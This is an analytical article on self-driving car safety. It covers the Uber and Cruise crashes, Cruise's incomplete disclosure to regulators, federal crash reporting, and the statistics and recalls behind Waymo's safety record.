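Uber's cars had cameras pointed at their operators, so the company could have checked whether they were paying attention, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, including Cruise, used two operators.

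Uber stopped testing after the crash, and eight days later Arizona suspended the company's permission to test. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, drove at no more than 25 mph and put two people in each car. A camera now sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a separate safety department, which it had lacked.

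The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. But the engineers had studied this crash when they revised the software, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar situation.

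### San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had no operator in its car. After the crash, Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of the company's dealings with regulators, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed a street against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car then hit her, and the times below are counted from that moment.

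| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car, one lane over, is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| +3.8 | Traction control activates as she resists the car's movement |
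| +5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. People typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would then have needed more than a second to stop.

This comparison is too generous to a computer, which can react much faster. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which gave it about 2.1 seconds to do so after the Nissan hit her. The Cruise software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planner did not account for the possibility that they might collide or that she might end up in the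 car's lane. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

The second movement is harder to excuse. After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop or pull over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. It located the impact by checking where it had last tracked nearby objects. The pedestrian was lying in front of the car, but the lidar sensors it used for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for the less drastic response of pulling over.

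The car was already in the outermost lane, so its own rules did not require it to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the place where it had stopped. One side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Exponent found no failed sensor or computer.

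Cruise designed the pull-over to reach the "minimal risk condition" that Level 4 requires. Leaving the traffic lane usually reduces risk after a scraped door, but any movement is dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise's software acted on its best guess about the impact without allowing for the harm if that guess was wrong. Even if pulling over spared other drivers a blocked lane 99 times and dragged a person once, it would be much better to stay put all 100 times.

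The software treated every object it hit, except vehicles and similarly large objects, as a possible person. A safer rule would therefore keep the car still after hitting such an object until somebody had confirmed that nobody was underneath. Cruise's remote assistants could not have prevented the movement, because the car stood still for only about 0.05 seconds. According to the company's interview notes, one assistant saw and heard the collision and another saw the car already pulling over.

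Exponent worked for Cruise. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published annex is heavily redacted. The findings about the pull-over are more credible than the favourable comparison with human drivers because they are damaging to Cruise. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning behind either conclusion.

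### What Cruise told regulators

A Cruise engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. the next day that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day, including those from NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole crash and let the "video speak for itself". Its staff did not point out the dragging in the briefings, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours. Cruise employees say they also showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments without technical problems, and discussed the dragging with them.

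Cruise gave the media less information, showing reporters a video that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff had drafted a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact. They did not yet know this was wrong, but Cruise failed to correct the public account after it found out.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise played or tried to play the full video, though a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV was shown. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused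 the first collision.

The review drew on more than 205,000 documents and on interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors. However, the lawyers were working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. The review's conclusion about intent therefore deserves less confidence than its timeline.

Even on the most charitable reading, Cruise let a regulator's knowledge of the most important fact depend on an internet connection and on somebody happening to ask the right question. Regulators rely on companies for sensor recordings and for much of the evidence in a safety case. Once a company has left out something this important, regulators have good reason to doubt the rest of its evidence, even where it is sound.

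Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or senior engineer approve each crash report, and that Cruise amend its reports as new facts emerged. By then the company had suspended its driverless service. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt had resigned, nine other executives had lost their jobs and Cruise had laid off 24% of its staff. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating the company.

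In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and turn to automation for privately owned cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the robotaxi service. GM did not cite the 2023 crash, but the crash had stopped the service, which GM would have had to rebuild.

### The federal crash-reporting order

After the Tempe crash, NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate each company's safeguards, including how it keeps operators attentive. NHTSA's order of June 2021 instead requires companies to report crashes after they happen. The order covers manufacturers and operators of vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving at Levels 3 to 5, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving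 System Equipped Vehicles* (2021). Before the order, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA had few timely sources of crash reports, and these differed between companies.

Such an order would probably not have revealed the danger at Uber. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents while its system was driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. NHTSA would not have learned from these numbers about operators on their phones or software that withheld braking for a second.

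The order was in force when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and Cruise filed one-day, ten-day and thirty-day reports with NHTSA. But companies write these reports themselves, so regulators get a reliable account only if the companies include the important facts.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The law firm Sidley says in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that this version keeps the order's basic structure but significantly eases some reporting duties. For example, companies no longer have to report some minor crashes of automated vehicles, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, says in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*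 (2025) that the changes will let developers work faster and spend less time on unnecessary process.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since a scrape at walking pace often reveals little about safety and every report takes time to write and read. But a minor crash can also be the first sign of a fault that later injures someone. The change also makes crash counts harder to compare over time, because a company can report fewer crashes after June 2025 without its vehicles driving any more safely. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so there can be more reports than crashes.

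## Waymo on city streets: measuring whether a driverless fleet is safer than people

In 2016, before anyone could hail a driverless taxi, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to be shown to be safer than human drivers. They started from the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Deaths are so rare that even a fleet that drives badly can cover millions of miles without killing anyone.

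### How many miles are enough

Suppose deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that a fleet covers n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that a fleet with no deaths is safer than human drivers, n must be so large that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of the same record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

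A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and this is the easiest case, in which the fleet causes no deaths. A fleet that caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are far more common, so 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

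Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before releasing them. Waymo's record is consistent with this conclusion. The company had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) by the end of June 2026, but it drove nearly all of them after opening its service to the public in 2020. It therefore had to use other evidence, which it assembles in its safety case, to decide that the cars were safe enough before release.

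The formula assumes that λ stays the same for all n miles, but Waymo keeps changing its software. At four million miles a week, a new version covers 20 million miles in its first five weeks. If nobody dies in those miles, the formula rules out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Counting earlier miles as well requires assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. That is usually plausible, but not every update is meant to make the car more cautious. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively.

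Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of its total. Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they give an earlier warning. At its average rate, Waymo has about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. A release that doubled the rate would lead to about 21, which would be hard to attribute to chance. A doubling of the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

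### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of who was at fault. The last two columns of the table are derived from the reductions Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
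|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

According to the published figures, Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore have had 58 (55/0.9482), which means Waymo had three. The rates for each city imply that two of these happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

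With only three serious crashes, Waymo may have been lucky. If its cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance in the long run, they would still have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. If they averaged only 0.62, they would have a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing both averages by 58 and subtracting the results from 1 gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction. For injury crashes, the same method gives 79% to 85%.

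These intervals account only for chance, and the count of three serious crashes may also be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it has not obtained the report. Waymo's published data to December 2025 (35 fewer crashes, or 92%) also imply three serious crashes, so the count did not rise in the first half of 2026, over roughly 100 million miles in which human drivers would have had about 20. The cars may have done that well, or some police reports may still have been missing.

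Some evidence suggests that reports are missing. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review of the federal crash files, Reyes (2026) found four Waymo crashes between June 2025 and July 2026 labelled as serious with a hospital stay. If all four belong in the count and none is already there, the total rises to seven and the reduction becomes 88%, with an interval of 75% to 95%. That is still a large improvement on human drivers, but the estimate is sensitive to a few police reports.

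### The fatal crashes

Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by the end of August 2026. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* says that the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them. All three Waymos were empty.

The first crash happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to Waymo's account in NBC Bay Area, a vehicle travelling at extreme speed hit another vehicle, which then hit the back of a Waymo stopped in traffic. One person died and seven were injured. The stationary Waymo probably could not have prevented the crash.

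On 14 September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe slowed to turn right and yield to a pedestrian, and a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car hit the rider and drove off, according to local reporting relayed by Boing Boing (2025). Reyes adds that the Waymo had slowed to 8 mph and that police later identified the other driver. That driver's flight does not explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo. How abruptly the Waymo slowed would matter, and the published account of its movements comes from the company.

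The third crash, in Dallas on 7 August 2026, resembles the Cruise crash of 2023. An SUV hit a man in the road and threw him into the opposite lane, where he and a Waymo collided. Police say the Waymo hit him, but Waymo told CBS News that he struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him in advance and slowed to about 5 mph (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). If Waymo's account is right, its software handled the situation much better than Cruise's did, though Reyes notes that nobody has yet established what caused any of the three deaths.

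The mileage to June 2026 covers only the first two crashes. Both count as serious under Waymo's rule, so they are probably two of its three serious crashes. In both, someone ran into the back of the Waymo car.

They also mean that Waymo can't use the calculation for a fleet without deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so a fleet with two could be safer than human drivers, equally safe or more dangerous. With two deaths, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance required rises from 275 million miles to 578 million. With three deaths, it is about 710 million. The fact that the Waymo was not at fault doesn't change this test, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which somebody hit a stationary car.

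Even the human death rate is an uncertain benchmark, because it changes over time and varies widely from place to place. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and a fleet that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* reproduces a company post about a study of the 50 largest American urban areas. The study found that, on ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Across all 50 areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on ordinary streets as on freeways. Judged against the national average, the same robotaxi would look dangerous in Memphis and safe in Boston.

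Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistical result on deaths, and points instead to its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of crashes, but Waymo built the simulations itself, and they cannot show crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

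### How to build a human benchmark

The human rates in the table depend on which crashes and miles Waymo counts. It starts with police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison, so the results cannot show how well it drives there.

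Waymo then counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were involved in one. Waymo is right to use the vehicle rate, although it makes human drivers look worse than they do in the crash totals that newspapers usually quote.

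Waymo also weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving there, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 4.8. Without the adjustment, the fleet would look worse because it drives more where crashes are common.

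The benchmark for injury crashes also includes a correction for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the benchmark divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The choice of correction therefore affects this result more than chance does. Waymo warns that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, so human drivers may do somewhat worse on those measures than the table shows.

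Waymo's own count needs matching rules too. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it can hide crashes that a robotaxi causes by stopping needlessly. In Denver on 27 August 2026, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into the back of a stopped Waymo. According to Westword, the two drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian, and the police cited the rear driver for following too closely. If the middle car had come to rest a metre earlier, Waymo would not have counted the crash, even if its car had caused it.

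### Who has checked the result

Waymo has an interest in these numbers. Its employees developed much of the method, and the company writes the crash reports. The Cruise case showed that such a report can leave out the most important fact. However, serious crashes also bring police, ambulances and often journalists. Waymo also publishes the data behind its results, so others can repeat the calculation.

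The method has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025 and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries and deployed airbags than the human benchmarks. Of the 11 crash types they compared, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, 96%, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. No type showed a significant increase. Reviewers can check whether the method suits the question, but they do not normally audit a company's mileage.

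Insurance claims are a different source of evidence from crash reports, because they depend on somebody seeking money. Waymo cites two studies done with Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These studies help check the crash data, but they are not independent of Waymo, which took part in the research.

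The best independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet completed peer review, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. The researchers read descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

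The researchers started with 1,692 federal records, which covered 977 incidents because many described the same crash. They then removed incidents on private property, those with a person driving and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. They judged that people might have reported 22% of these. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over almost 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 over about 222 billion, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's crash rate per mile was therefore 68% lower.

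The study found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, or 81% fewer for Waymo, according to Auto Service World. Both rates are less than half of those in Waymo's own comparison because the two teams counted different crashes, covered different periods and adjusted the human figures differently. Yet Waymo's comparison found a similar reduction of 82%. This agreement is better evidence than either number alone because it suggests that the result does not depend on one debatable correction.

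The two teams agree less well about San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction in crashes of only 35% there, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The gap is partly because IIHS included crashes without injuries. Its human figures also covered the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer, but its San Francisco result depends heavily on the weighting. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but this means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which human drivers might have had two crashes.

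IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures because no federal rule requires companies to report them. An error of a few percent would hardly matter, since the 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it claims. The larger problem is that other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to repeat the test on their cars. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every crash description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

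### Which human drivers?

The average driver is a convenient but fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Someone who never drives that way may reasonably ask whether a Waymo is safer than they are.

Much of Waymo's advantage comes at night. The second study in the company post that CleanTechnica reproduces matched human and Waymo driving by place, day of the week and hour. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekdays, human drivers crash at two to five times their overall average rate, and at weekends the figure is up to six times. Those hours account for 1.5% of human driving and about four times that share of Waymo's. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 53% of the difference arose between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

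This is 2.8 fewer injury crashes per million miles, close to the 3.1 in the comparison that does not adjust for time of day. Time of day therefore does not explain Waymo's advantage, and its rate was lower in every period the study examined. But the result also suggests that part of the benefit comes from replacing impaired drivers, which a sober driver would not gain by switching to Waymo.

Nobody can measure the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers directly, because no one records how many miles they drive. If they had half as many serious crashes as average drivers, or 29 instead of 58, Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer, with an interval of 70% to 98%. The same assumption would reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 82% to 64%. The true difference between average and attentive drivers could be larger than this.

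The age of the cars also matters, since newer cars often brake automatically in an emergency. CleanTechnica complains that Waymo's comparison does not account for this. The second Swiss Re study partly addresses this with a comparison limited to cars from model years 2018 to 2021, in which Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody on board to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its rate of crashes with a deployed airbag, which do not depend on having a passenger, is also 82% below the human rate. This is a convincing answer about injuries on board. But carrying passengers also requires empty miles, so the rate per mile understates the number of crashes per journey. If a car drives four empty miles for every six with a passenger, its 0.67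 injury crashes per million miles become 1.12 per million miles with a passenger, which is 70% below the human rate rather than 82%.

Whether Waymo makes a city safer depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, so its cars could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before the number of injury crashes rose. A ride that replaces a bus journey adds a little risk because it takes no human driver off the road. Crash rates per mile don't show how many rides are like this.

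### What an average can hide

Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians through June 2026, where human drivers would have had about 93. Such a record can still include a crash that a careful driver would have avoided. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company says in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that it was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. The quick braking counts in Waymo's favor, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly near a school, and the average across all pedestrian crashes doesn't show which matters more.

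A fleet can also repeat one mistake across many cars, because every Waymo with the same software may respond the same way to the same unusual scene. Thousands of people rarely make the same mistake for the same reason. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway in a single incident in November 2026. Once somebody notices such a fault, one correction can improve every car, which is impossible with human drivers.

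Sorting crashes by type only partly reveals such faults. The 11 types in Kusano and colleagues' study come from databases of human drivers' crashes, so a robotaxi that dragged somebody along the road would be counted simply as a pedestrian injury. Sudden braking is easier to test for, since it should lead other drivers to hit the car from behind. Front-to-rear collisions are Waymo's weakest category, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into human-driven cars, while Waymo's cars ran into somebody else 91% less often. Any needless braking has therefore not cancelled out the cars' other advantages.

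Other failures involve no crash but can still do harm. A car that blocks a fire engine, for example, may lead to someone's death. San Francisco transport officials were already asking for more data on such disruptions when Fortune (2023) reported on a Waymo that had held up traffic. Waymo replied that its statistics include crashes in which someone hits a stopped robotaxi, but those statistics do not measure the delay itself. Human drivers also block roads and ignore school buses, but nobody has a reliable rate per mile for either, so we cannot tell whether Waymo does so more or less often. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over the construction-zone incidents, even though the company said these involved no injuries or collisions.

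Waymo argues that waiting for a perfect system would lead to more deaths. It cites another RAND study, which modelled different release dates and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument depends on early cars being safer than human drivers and on the public continuing to accept them. Neither is certain, and Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber and Cruise crashes damaged public confidence and contributed to the closure of both programmes. On present evidence, Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, as measured by injuries, on the streets where they have driven. This is a good reason to let Waymo operate there, but it should still fix known faults even while its average remains good, because it can do so and keep the cars on the road.

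## Waymo's recalls and the California freeway ban

From May 2025 to November 2026, Waymo filed six safety recalls with NHTSA. In each case it changed the software or limited where the cars could drive, sometimes months before filing, and no cars had to go to a workshop. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and the public even if it has already fixed every car, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

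| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software, by late December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | Software, by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Weather and map limits, pending a final remedy |
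| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software, by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving, pending a remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Software, by 6 November 2026 |

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the figure of 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The first recall followed at least seven low-speed crashes in which the software failed to detect thin objects. In several of the later cases, the car detected what was in front of it but responded wrongly.

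### School buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. With this method and the existing feature combined, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gives this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

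On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It paused, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation that October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that other Waymo cars had already done something similar.

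Waymo's engineers had noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and in October they found the cause. The company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By then, cars had been driving with the fault for about two months, and it had led to 12 citations but no collisions.

Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more violations that November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day. It documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing.

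At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. A remote assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even if the November update had completely fixed the original fault, it would not have prevented this error. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

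On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations the agency knew about happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

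The absence of citations is good evidence for the improvements. At a rate of twelve in about seven weeks, there would have been more than 30 over the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and NHTSA's announcement, so luck is unlikely to explain why there were none. However, a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. If further changes were needed to stop the violations, the remedy in the original recall was not enough.

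### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for a response, which added to the congestion.

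Waymo's later figures of about 70 assistants for 3,000 cars help explain the problem. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait. If 700 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes, blocking a lane and holding up the vehicles behind it.

Staffing for average demand therefore works only while the cars' problems are unrelated. A power cut or an earthquake gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, just when fire engines and ambulances most need clear roads. State rules adopted in April 2026 partly address this by requiring companies to respond to emergency services' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).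 Companies must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

A company can also shorten the queue by having its cars send fewer requests. Fewer of the software's decisions are then checked, although the check can itself introduce an error, as it did in Austin.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during school drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

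Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to a peer-reviewed model. Assuming firm braking in both cases, Waymo is in effect claiming that the software braked roughly 0.3 seconds sooner than a person would have. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

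In the comparison, however, the human driver apparently also approaches at 17 mph. The square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it has braked, so a car that began braking at the same point would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)). A person reacts later and would have had to approach more slowly still, but a careful driver who saw a crossing guard, children and a row of double-parked cars might have been driving that slowly.

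NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for the location and time of day, and what it did after the impact. The NTSB is also conducting its own investigation. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentioned both investigations but reported no findings from either.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but kept driving. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

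A car should slow down for a shallow puddle, but if it stops suddenly on a fast road, it may be hit from behind. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of muddy water, so the software has to choose between slowing and stopping without knowing how deep the water is.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, as it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These restrictions work only if Waymo can predict where water will collect. Two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reports. NHTSA had also noted that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy.

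### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called driverless freeway operation "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master" in CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
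| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area |
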